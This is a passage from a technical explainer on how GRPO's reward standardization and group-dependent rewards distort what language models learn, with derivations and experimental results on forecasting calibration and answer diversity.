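Σ R(o)∇π(o) = E[R(o)∇log π(o)],

since ∇π(o) = π(o)∇log π(o). The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a training program can estimate it by sampling. It shifts the parameters in the direction that makes each sampled answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. This is the policy-gradient method.

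Policy-gradient estimates are noisy. If all rewards are positive, each sampled answer's reward pushes its probability up, even if the answer is bad. Training programs reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from each reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows why this leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one, so ∇log π(o) averages to zero, and multiplying it by a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer still gives an average of zero.

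The literature calls the reward minus the baseline the advantage. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO saves that expense by sampling G answers to the same prompt and using their mean reward. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which has a simple effect:

rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − average of the other rewards).

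The other answers' average is a valid baseline, so the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, or three quarters of it with groups of four and fifteen sixteenths with groups of sixteen. This factor is the same for every prompt and acts like a slightly lower learning rate. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) removes it by subtracting the other answers' average directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the two methods are otherwise identical.

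A program scores every forecast in a group on the same outcome, so the other forecasts' average reward is correlated with that outcome. The rule for subtracted baselines allows this correlation, and *AlphaBet* proves that the factor (G − 1)/G still applies.

### What the division rewards

In the running example, the forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that the day stays dry. Suppose a model with that belief samples four probabilities for a dry day (0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9), and the reward is the negative Brier score.

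| Forecast | Reward minus mean, dry day | Reward minus mean, wet day | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the honest forecast has the highest expected advantage and a forecast of 0.9 has the lowest, but with it, 0.9 has the highest. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 on a dry day and 0.168 on a wet one. Dividing by these numbers gives the two days equal weight, even though the gap between good and bad forecasts is about three times as large on a wet day. This weakens the large penalty for a confident miss, which had kept the forecasts honest.

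Proposition 2 of *AlphaBet* states the general result. Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would receive if outcome x occurred. Programs add a tiny constant ε to the divisor so that they never divide by zero. In a large group, the expected update then points in the direction that the same proper score would give a forecaster whose belief was

t(x) = [q(x) / (σ(x) + ε)] / Σ [q(y) / (σ(y) + ε)],

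where the sum runs over all outcomes y. This is a tilted belief of the same kind as the one produced by dividing by a baseline's score, with the spread of the group's rewards in place of the baseline's error. The target equals the true belief only if the spread is the same under every outcome. In the table, it is about 0.87, which is why 0.9 does best of the four.

A second argument in the paper shows that no choice of proper score can avoid the problem in general. Suppose a developer doubles the reward whenever the day is dry. The doubled score is improper, and the optimal report for a belief of 0.7 rises to 0.82. But the change also doubles the standard deviation on dry days, so with a negligible ε every standardized advantage stays the same. The two scores have different optimal reports but would train the model identically, so the training can't preserve the incentives of both.

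### Why forecasts run toward 0 or 1

Unlike a fixed baseline, which distorts the incentive for honest reports by a fixed amount, standardized rewards distort it by an amount that depends on the model's current forecasts and so changes as the model learns. For a yes-or-no event, the result follows from the definition of a proper score.

Let S₁(p) be the reward for a forecast p if the event happens and S₀(p) the reward if it doesn't. As in the proof that propriety conflicts with equitability, a smooth proper score satisfies, for every r between 0 and 1,

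r·S₁′(r) + (1 − r)·S₀′(r) = 0.

Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around r with a small standard deviation s. The score is then nearly a straight line across the cluster, and the spread of the rewards is s times the steepness of that line. The equation fixes the ratio of the two slopes, whichever proper score the developer chose:

σ₁/σ₀ = (1 − r)/r.

Dividing the two probabilities by these spreads multiplies the true odds by r/(1 − r):

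target odds = [q/(1 − q)] · [r/(1 − r)].

If a model starts with honest forecasts of 0.7, the true odds are 7 to 3, so the target odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. Once the forecasts cluster around 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and after that to 0.97. In a real training run, the forecasts move gradually instead of jumping to each target, but the target stays ahead of them and they keep rising toward 1.

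Under the same approximation, the size of a standardized reward depends only on how far a forecast lies from the group's average. A forecast z standard deviations above the average gets about +z if the event happens and −z if it does not. Its expected advantage is (2q − 1)z, which favors higher forecasts when the belief q is above one half and lower ones when it is below. Absolute error and win rates reward forecasters in the same way. At a belief of exactly one half, every forecast has an expected advantage of zero, so training does not correct a model that already reports 0.9.

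*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Each update then depends on which of the model's two forecasts scored higher, but not on the margin.

The formula for the target odds is an approximation that requires three conditions. The group must be large enough for its standard deviation to be close to σ(x). The forecasts must be much closer to each other than to 0 or 1. And ε must be much smaller than the spread of the rewards, because otherwise the divisor is nearly constant and the tilt fades. The last condition usually holds, since *AlphaBet* used an ε of one millionth.

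The second condition often fails early in training. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rewards vary equally under both outcomes, and standardization causes no distortion. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated the advantages at several stages of training for an event with a true probability of 0.7. Standardization had almost no effect when the forecasts were evenly spread. Once they were concentrated near the truth, it gave overconfident forecasts advantages that were too high, and this error grew as the model became more confident. For the Brier score, the target formula gives 0.70 at the first of these stages and about 0.79 at the second, where the forecasts are still fairly scattered. A model can learn roughly the right probability before the division starts to move its forecasts away from it.

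The proof also assumes that the model's evidence is fixed, but a model that searches the web may find different articles each time it answers. And the proof describes only the direction of a single update. The weights change with the model, so the training run as a whole doesn't maximize any one objective.

### Several outcomes

With more than two possible outcomes, dividing rewards by their spread does not always produce overconfidence. *AlphaBet* proves that the target is at least as concentrated as the true belief if more likely outcomes have smaller reward spreads. Otherwise, the division can flatten the forecast or move probability to the wrong outcome.

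Suppose a model correctly believes that three candidates have chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent. Its sampled forecasts stay close to those numbers and vary only in the first candidate's share, with the rest split equally between the other two. Under the Brier score, the rewards are one and a half times as spread out if the first candidate wins as if either of the others does. Standardizing divides by this spread, so the variation in the favorite's share moves the target to about 31, 35 and 35 percent, putting the favorite behind the other two.

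### Experiments with yes-or-no outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect in a setting where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, drew a rate for each category at random between 0 and 1, and drew each answer from its category's rate. In place of a language model, they used a simple table that learned, for each category, how often to output each of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it with PPO, RLOO, standard GRPO and GRPO without the division, using the log score as the reward.

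Standard GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for categories with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for the rest. Its calibration error was 0.239. Such reports should give an error of about 0.24, because rates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99. The error was 0.002 for GRPO without the division, 0.002 for RLOO and 0.005 for PPO.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from an experiment. Researchers had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells and measured how other genes responded. The model received the name of the targeted gene and a list of 15 marker genes, and had to give the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, of a strong effect. Half the cases had a strong effect. Bereket and Leskovec tested the model on targeted genes that were not in the training data.

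| | Calibration error | Ranking score (AUROC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic data, no division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR, GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CRISPR, no division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Accuracy barely changed because it counts only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50 percent. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the problem. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an effect gets a higher forecast than one without. It fell because a model that reports only extremes gives nearly the same forecast to a case with a 60 percent chance of an effect as to one with a 90 percent chance.

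The CRISPR groups had only four forecasts each, so the distortion doesn't require a large group. The size of the CRISPR gap depends on the choice of checkpoint, however. Bereket and Leskovec chose the step at which the other three methods did best. They used the same step for standard GRPO to see where the training led, even though its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. A developer who stopped standard GRPO at its best validation reward would presumably have kept a less overconfident model.

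PPO and GRPO usually limit, or "clip", how far a single batch of answers can move the model. Clipping introduces its own bias, but the experiments also ruled it out as the cause of the overconfidence. In the synthetic experiment, changing the clipping threshold and the number of updates per batch made almost no difference to calibration. In the CRISPR experiment, all four methods used clipping, and only standard GRPO became overconfident.

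### AlphaBet's training runs

*AlphaBet* tests the division on a harder task, in which the model, GLM-4.5-Air, has to find its own evidence. It searches an archive of dated news articles, reads some of them, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each outcome. It trained on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. It forecast each event on several dates and could see only articles published by then, so each event's outcome provided a reward for every forecast date.

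Without the division, this training worked well. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 (all Brier scores here use the original scale from 0 to 2), and its top choice was right 50.5 percent of the time, up from 41.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model, scored 0.624 with the same tools. On FutureX, another set of forecasting questions, the trained model's score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668 on the 230 events. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

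Most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. The experimenters saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to models that could not search. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Having the trained model instead of the untrained one read the same articles improved the score by about 0.06.

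To isolate the effect of the division, the researchers ran two pairs of training runs, one with the Brier score as the reward and one with the log score. Each pair had one run with the division and one without it. Everything else within a pair stayed the same, including the groups of 16 forecasts. The table gives the results after 39 training steps. Higher log scores are better.

| | Brier reward, with division | Brier reward, no division | Log reward, with division | Log reward, no division |
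|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Unusable forecasts, out of 3,188 | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Dividing by the standard deviation worsened the Brier score by 0.090 under the Brier reward and by 0.092 under the log reward. The log score fell by 0.490 and 0.585, respectively. The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731, so standardized training apparently made the model worse. With the log reward, the model apparently ended up slightly worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.771.

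Unusable forecasts account for some of the first difference. They count as the worst possible score, and the model trained on standardized Brier rewards produced 121 of them. Leaving them out of each average reduces the gap in Brier score to about 0.04. Under the log reward, where both versions had few unusable forecasts, the gap stays at about 0.09. The log-reward comparison is therefore the cleaner evidence, although the program treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep rewards finite, which makes the log score slightly improper for very unlikely outcomes.

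The paper's statistical tests use only questions on which both versions gave usable forecasts. Dividing significantly worsened both scores under both rewards but did not significantly change accuracy. The paper also splits the Brier score into reliability, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Most of the worsening was in reliability. The standardized models ranked the outcomes about as well as the others did but gave too much probability to the outcomes they ranked highest. The theory allows other distortions when there are several outcomes, but here the model became overconfident. The confidence intervals reflect differences among questions but not among repeated training runs, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

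### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many developers use GRPO on mathematics or programming, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation does much less harm there. The reward on a single prompt depends only on the answer, so the division has no uncertain outcomes to reweight, and the best answer stays the best. The division does change how much each prompt counts, just as normalizing a benchmark score changes how much each task counts.

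If a model solves a problem with probability p, its rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation gives a problem that the model solves 99 percent or 1 percent of the time about five times the weight of one it solves half the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average success rate p. Both averages are highest when the model solves every problem, so the choice between them matters only when progress on one problem comes at the expense of another. Raising the success rate on a problem from 95 to 100 percent adds 0.45 on the arcsine scale, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.20, although the second change produces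 twice as many additional correct answers. A developer could want either set of priorities, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the choice hard to see.

Liu and colleagues propose no longer dividing by the standard deviation, and call their method Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They also stop dividing by the length of the answer. Dividing by length weakens the penalty per word on long wrong answers, so a model can reduce its penalty by rambling. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose similarly with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. They made both changes at once, and the shorter answers are probably due to the second, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

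Removing the division doesn't remove every bias. Some programs discard groups in which all the answers got the same reward, since those provide nothing to learn from. Suppose a program samples two answers to a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time. Every group it keeps has one right and one wrong answer, so the group average is always 0.5, and a right answer appears to be 0.5 better than average when it is really 0.1 better. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that standardization rescales this error but does not eliminate it.

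### The case for dividing

The usual argument for dividing by the standard deviation is stability. Without it, a prompt on which the rewards vary by 1 changes the model a hundred times as much as one on which they vary by 0.01, and a few extreme rewards can dominate an update. But when a group's forecasts are practically identical, dividing by the tiny spread in their rewards turns differences that are nearly all noise into full-sized advantages. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that a small standard deviation can itself make the gradients unstable.

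Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) encountered both sides of this trade-off in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward and forecasts in groups of four. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, that share fell to 7.9 percent.

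These shares alone don't prove overconfidence, because some questions have near-certain answers. The model's explanations are stronger evidence. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it called the probability "extremely low, almost zero" and reported 0.000. Turtel and colleagues' explanation of the problem is similar to the derivation above. An overconfident forecast usually gains a little reward and occasionally loses a lot, and the division shrinks the rare large loss that the model needs to learn from.

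The model trained without the division had a different fault. Some of its answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into meaningless fragments. Turtel and colleagues responded by deducting reward for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. With these penalties and 100,000 additional questions, training without the division lowered the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192 and its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.054 on 1,265 test questions. Polymarket's prices still scored much better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

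Needing such penalties is a drawback of dropping the division, but it seems a minor one for forecasting. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far one bad forecast can move the model. The log score has no such limit unless the developer imposes one, so the argument for dividing is stronger there. But dividing also did the most damage to AlphaBet's usable forecasts under the log score. Liu and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning programs more often standardize advantages over a whole batch of prompts. In a large batch, one outcome has little effect on the divisor, so most of the tilt should disappear, as it does when a weather service pools its errors before dividing.

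### What developers of forecasting models do

Several teams that train language models to forecast have stopped dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and co-authors also omitted this step in their later comparison of five proper scores. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on Brier rewards, subtracting the group's mean but not dividing.

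According to *AlphaBet*, OpenForecaster does the same. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* introduced this 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on questions generated from daily news. Training improved its accuracy and calibration. The model gives an answer in its own words and states a confidence. Its reward, like the one Damani and colleagues used, combines a Brier term for the confidence with a bonus for a correct answer, so the model does best by giving the most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. Subtracting the mean doesn't change that incentive.

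Dropping the division may not be enough to produce calibrated forecasts. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding each forecast against the game's final result failed. They attribute this to the noise in a single outcome and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They instead rewarded forecasts for matching how often teams had won from similar positions in past games, and did not apply the updates to the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the calibration of the betting market.

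That remedy needs many comparable past cases, which exist for football but not for most news events. Bereket and Leskovec raise this objection to any training on estimated probabilities, and add that such training leaves a model less room to become more precise than the estimates. Their own models, trained on single outcomes, became well calibrated once rewards were no longer divided by their standard deviation, so noisy outcomes don't always prevent calibration.

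## Rewards that depend on the other sampled answers

Subtracting the group's average reward is safe as long as an answer doesn't affect what the other answers in its group earn. Developers have deliberately designed some newer rewards that violate this condition. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of answers, so developers who want variety have to judge each answer partly by the rest of its group. Subtracting the mean then changes what the model learns and can produce the uniformity the developer was trying to prevent.

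### Rewards that look at the whole group

A diversity bonus rewards an answer for differing from the others. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers to each prompt. They multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, according to a trained classifier.

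Coverage rewards count the different correct answers in a group. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026), a correct diagnosis that appears three times earns a third of a point each time, so each distinct correct diagnosis adds one point to the group's total. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, also measures the group as a whole.

Other developers want a model's answers to follow a target distribution, for instance when it simulates survey respondents. Models are often bad at this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to toss a coin with a 0.5 percent chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 68 percent. Their reward is higher for answers that are too rare in the rest of the group.

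The reward can also be a win rate within the group. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators this way, using a judge model to compare every pair of images made from the same prompt.

### The weight on the others' rewards

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, which Junyi Gao and colleagues published in November 2026, derives the effect of subtracting the mean from such rewards. Let a model sample K answers independently, and let own(y) be the reward that an answer y can expect for itself. Let ext(y) be the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect when y is in their group. The expected update is then proportional to

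E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) ∇log π(y)].

An update that raises the group's average reward needs α = 1. GRPO has α = −1/(K − 1).

The proof applies the policy-gradient formula to the group's total reward. For each answer y, the formula multiplies ∇log π(y) by the sum of y's own reward and the other answers' rewards. Averaging over the other answers turns this sum into own(y) + ext(y). GRPO instead multiplies ∇log π(y) by a constant times the difference between y's reward and the others' average, and the same averaging turns that difference into own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero. It stays when rewards depend on the group, and GRPO then wrongly subtracts it instead of adding it.

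Each answer is in effect scored by its reward minus the others' average, and these differences always sum to zero across the group. Training can therefore favor an answer because it lowers the others' rewards. Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule uses the same formula, but a forecaster's report there does not affect the other forecasters' scores. In Hudson's scheme for predictions that change the outcome, a predictor can affect its rival's score. The subtraction is useful there because it cancels the benefit of manipulation, but with a diversity bonus it cancels a benefit that the developer wanted.

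### Groups of two

As a simple example, suppose the model samples two answers per prompt, and an answer of quality q earns a reward of q(1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Two different answers of quality 0.8 earn 2.4 each, while two copies of one such answer earn 0.8 each. But in both pairs each answer's reward equals the pair's average, so all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the difference in reward between the pairs.

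If the two answers differ in quality, the bonus does harm. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.1 without the bonus. With it, the answers earn 2.4 and 1.8 because they are different, and the advantages become 0.3 and −0.3, which triples the pressure to abandon the slightly worse answer.

Training a model to match a distribution fails in a similar way. Gao and colleagues use a reward of 2t(y) minus the share of the other answers that equal y, where t(y) is the target probability. The reward's average over the group is highest only when the model's distribution equals the target, so it does for sampled answers what the Brier score does for stated probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes to a survey question. If a group contains one yes and one no, they earn 1.2 and 0.8, so yes scores above the group average and becomes more likely, while no becomes less likely.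 If the two answers match, they earn the same reward and neither probability changes. The model therefore drifts toward always saying yes.

Larger groups help only partly. When a bonus averages the distances between answers, each distance counts for both answers in the pair, so an answer's total effect on the group's bonuses is twice its effect on its own bonus. The true gradient therefore gives the bonus a weight of 2, while GRPO gives it a weight of 1 − 1/(K − 1). GRPO keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the true weight, which is always less than half. Applying the same weights to the survey question gives the last column of the table.

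| Answers per prompt | Surviving share of a pairwise bonus | Where GRPO settles if the target is 60% yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% yes |
| 4 | 1/3 | 80% yes |
| 8 | 3/7 | 73% yes |
| Very many | 1/2 | 70% yes |

### Win rates within the group

Win rates have the opposite problem. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so win rates within a group always average one half, and no change to the model can raise the group's total. GRPO still updates the model. When one answer's win rate rises, the others' win rates fall by the same total amount, and GRPO's negative α turns that loss into a further gain for the first answer. The win rate therefore has a weight of 1 + 1/(K − 1), or K/(K − 1), compared with 1 for an ordinary reward. This weight is 2 in groups of two and 1.14 in groups of eight.

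This amplification matters only when a developer adds the win rate to some other reward. Otherwise, it changes the size of the training steps, and the model still moves toward answers that beat its current ones. But if the judge's preferences form a cycle, there may be no answer for the model to settle on.

Wang and colleagues turned to win rates because their reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation exaggerated the differences. Scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. With win rates, results on their own benchmark improved by 5.84 percent overall. But if the judge ranks a group without ties, the win rates are evenly spaced whether the images are nearly identical or very different, so small differences still produce full-sized advantages. The method therefore relies on the judge being right about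 close pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each separately, which seems plausible.

Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead matches each new answer with a few opponents and estimates its strength with a Bradley–Terry model. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has a judge pick winners over several rounds.

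### Crediting what an answer adds

Gao and colleagues correct the update by comparing the group with and without each answer. Their method, Team-GRPO, gives answer k an advantage of

K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without k).

The second average doesn't involve answer k, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. The first average includes answer k's full effect on all the sampled answers, so α equals 1.

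For example, suppose three answers have equal quality, two of them are identical, and each answer's bonus is the share of the other answers that differ from it. The bonuses are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. GRPO gives the different answer an advantage of 0.33. Without that answer, the average bonus would fall from 0.67 to 0, so Team-GRPO gives it an advantage of 2, which is six times as large. A factor of 1.5 comes from GRPO shrinking even an ordinary reward by a third in a group of three. The remaining factor of four comes from GRPO leaving out part of the bonus.

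Distance-based rewards need no extra model calls, because the program has already computed all the distances and only has to leave some out. If a judge scores whole sets, each group needs K more judgments. In groups of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing baseline from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch.

Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier than those of RLOO, which subtracts the other answers' average reward. In Gao and colleagues' exact calculations for a small example, Team-GRPO had 1.1 to 2.1 times RLOO's variance in the groups of four or more answers they tested, and 5.3 times in groups of three. The extra noise seems acceptable, since using more prompts per step reduces noise but doesn't reduce GRPO's bias.

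Researchers had already found special cases of the correction. If every answer receives the group's pass@k result, subtracting the mean leaves zero for all of them. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives unbiased estimators that avoid this, including one that credits an answer with what it adds to the best reward in a set. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) reduces that estimator's noise by subtracting from each answer's credit the average credit of the others, recomputed as if that answer did not exist. Without the recomputation, the other credits would depend on whether that answer outdid them, and subtracting them would bring back a bias. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the method cut the variance of the gradient by 77 percent on average.

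Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, apply the idea to numerical predictions. They treat a model's sampled numbers as one forecast and score it with the continuous ranked probability score. In their example, the true value is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8. Removing the 8 worsens the score by 0.36 and removing the 3 worsens it by 0.11, so the 8 gets more credit even though it is further from the true value. This is because it is the only sample on the high side. Park and colleagues caution that the score is proper for the model's full distribution, but a reward computed from a few samples may not be. With K samples, their reward measures the spread as (K − 1)/K of its true value on average, so it slightly favors forecasts that are too narrow.

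### Testing the predictions

Gao and colleagues first tested the theory on multiple-choice prompts, where they could directly read the probability a 9-billion-parameter model gave each answer. The four options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and answers earned a bonus for differing from each other. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, as predicted, even when the bonus was five times as large. With groups of four, the theory predicted 87.5 percent on the best option, and the trained model gave it 87.8 percent. Team-GRPO spread the probability over all four options, at about 54, 29, 14 and 4 percent, also as predicted. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gave an exact prediction, the errors over the four options totaled at most 1.8 percentage points.

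They then used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and training rewarded it for matching that country's distribution. The table shows the squared error on 510 new questions, on which the untrained model had an error of 0.197.

| Training method | 2 answers per question | 4 answers | 8 answers |
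|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward, group mean subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two answers per question, GRPO made the model far worse than before training. The model gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 97 percent of the test items. Also dividing by the standard deviation did not help. Subtracting a baseline from outside the group, which makes α zero, gave an error of 0.131.

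The second row shows that a large enough group can make the bias unimportant. Arabi and colleagues proved that subtracting the mean adds a push toward fewer distinct answers, with a weight of one over the group size. Their reward already counts matching answers at double strength, so only this small push remains. With their groups of 64, it moves the best distribution by at most 0.016. When they tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA and a task about drawing balls from an urn, training removed 80 to 92 percent of the avoidable error. However, their prompts stated the target percentages, while Gao and colleagues' model had to infer them from the country.

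For open-ended answers, Gao and colleagues used *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether a model can give several answers that are both good and different. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that 20 leading models were much less varied than human writers. The benchmark counts the distinct answers among ten samples and computes a utility that adds up the quality of each answer that differs from the earlier ones, with less weight on later samples. Gao and colleagues' training reward multiplied each answer's quality by one plus twice its average distance to the other answers.

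| Model | Utility | Distinct answers | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

The model trained with GRPO in groups of two output 23 in seven of ten samples when prompted for a random prime between 1 and 50. The Team-GRPO version produced six different primes. Team-GRPO mostly preserved variety that the untrained model already had, while improving quality. The size of its lead is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, but scores from a separate judge model also put it ahead at both group sizes.

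Li and colleagues had better results with a similar reward, even though they subtract the group mean. Trained with groups of eight, their 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after training on quality alone. This is consistent with the theory, in which part of the bonus survives in groups of eight. Their reward also gives nothing to an answer that matches all the others, so the incentive to differ is strong to begin with. The two studies used different models and distance measures, and neither shows how much Li and colleagues would gain from the correction.

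### When a larger bonus is enough

A developer can sometimes keep GRPO and raise the bonus to make up for the lost share. The correction is exact if the bonus treats both answers in a pair alike, as a plain penalty for matching answers does. The bonus then has to be three times as large in groups of four and 7/3 times as large in groups of eight. In the multiple-choice test, tripling the bonus gave GRPO almost exactly the same result as Team-GRPO. Raising the bonus doesn't help in groups of two, because GRPO cancels all of it.

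When quality is multiplied by distance, the better answer in a pair gets more reward from the same distance. This breaks the symmetry between the two answers, so in general no multiplier is exactly right. In calculations with graded quality and distance, the best multiplier achieved 11 percent of the attainable group reward with two answers, 89 percent with four and 96 percent with eight. Retuning the multiplier may therefore be good enough in practice for groups of eight.

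Larger groups can make the problem worse. *Poly-EPO* (2026) rewards sets of answers for being correct and for using different strategies, and it uses its own estimator rather than GRPO. Gao and colleagues calculate that a model trained with GRPO on a reward of this type would reach 67 percent of the attainable value in groups of two but only 44 percent in groups of eight. In the larger groups, it would settle on a single correct strategy.

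A bonus with a fixed total avoids the loss. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write hard optimization problems and ranks each problem by how rare its structure is within the group, so the bonus always averages one half and subtracting the mean doesn't weaken it. In a group of two, the answers would still tie whether or not they matched, so this bonus also works only in groups of at least three.

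### What did the developer want?

The case for α = 1 assumes that the developer cares about the group's total reward. Gao and colleagues argue that this is true for most of the methods they reviewed, because developers evaluate those methods by properties of whole sets of answers, such as pass@k or distance to a target distribution. A developer might instead want to judge each answer by its own reward with the other answers held fixed, which means α = 0, and Gao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for that too. It is hard to see why a developer would want an answer to gain when the others lose. If users will see only one answer, GRPO's higher first-answer quality is attractive, but a developer could get that by training on quality without the diversity bonus.

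Team-GRPO is the wrong choice for win rates. The average win rate is one half with or without a given answer, so every advantage would be zero and Wang and colleagues' image generator would learn nothing. They want better individual images, which the group's total doesn't measure.

Some developers knowingly accept the change of objective. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) trains several models together so that at least one of them solves each problem. Crediting each answer with what it adds to the best reward would be unbiased, but it often gives no training signal, because when two answers are correct, neither adds anything. The paper therefore subtracts the group mean to get a denser signal, acknowledges that the result is biased, and works out which objective the method optimizes instead.

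## Relative scores that stay proper, and how to test one

A percent improvement is easy to read because the baseline scores zero and a perfect forecast scores one. *Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) develops a rule that gives the same two scores and is still strictly proper on every question.

### Winkler's asymmetric rule

For Brier scores and a baseline probability b, the rule is

W(p, x) = [(b − x)² − (p − x)²] / T,

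where T is (1 − b)² if the report p is at or above b, and b² if it is below. The numerator is the gain in Brier score over the baseline. T is the largest gain available on the forecaster's side of the baseline, which goes to someone who reports 1 or 0 and is right.

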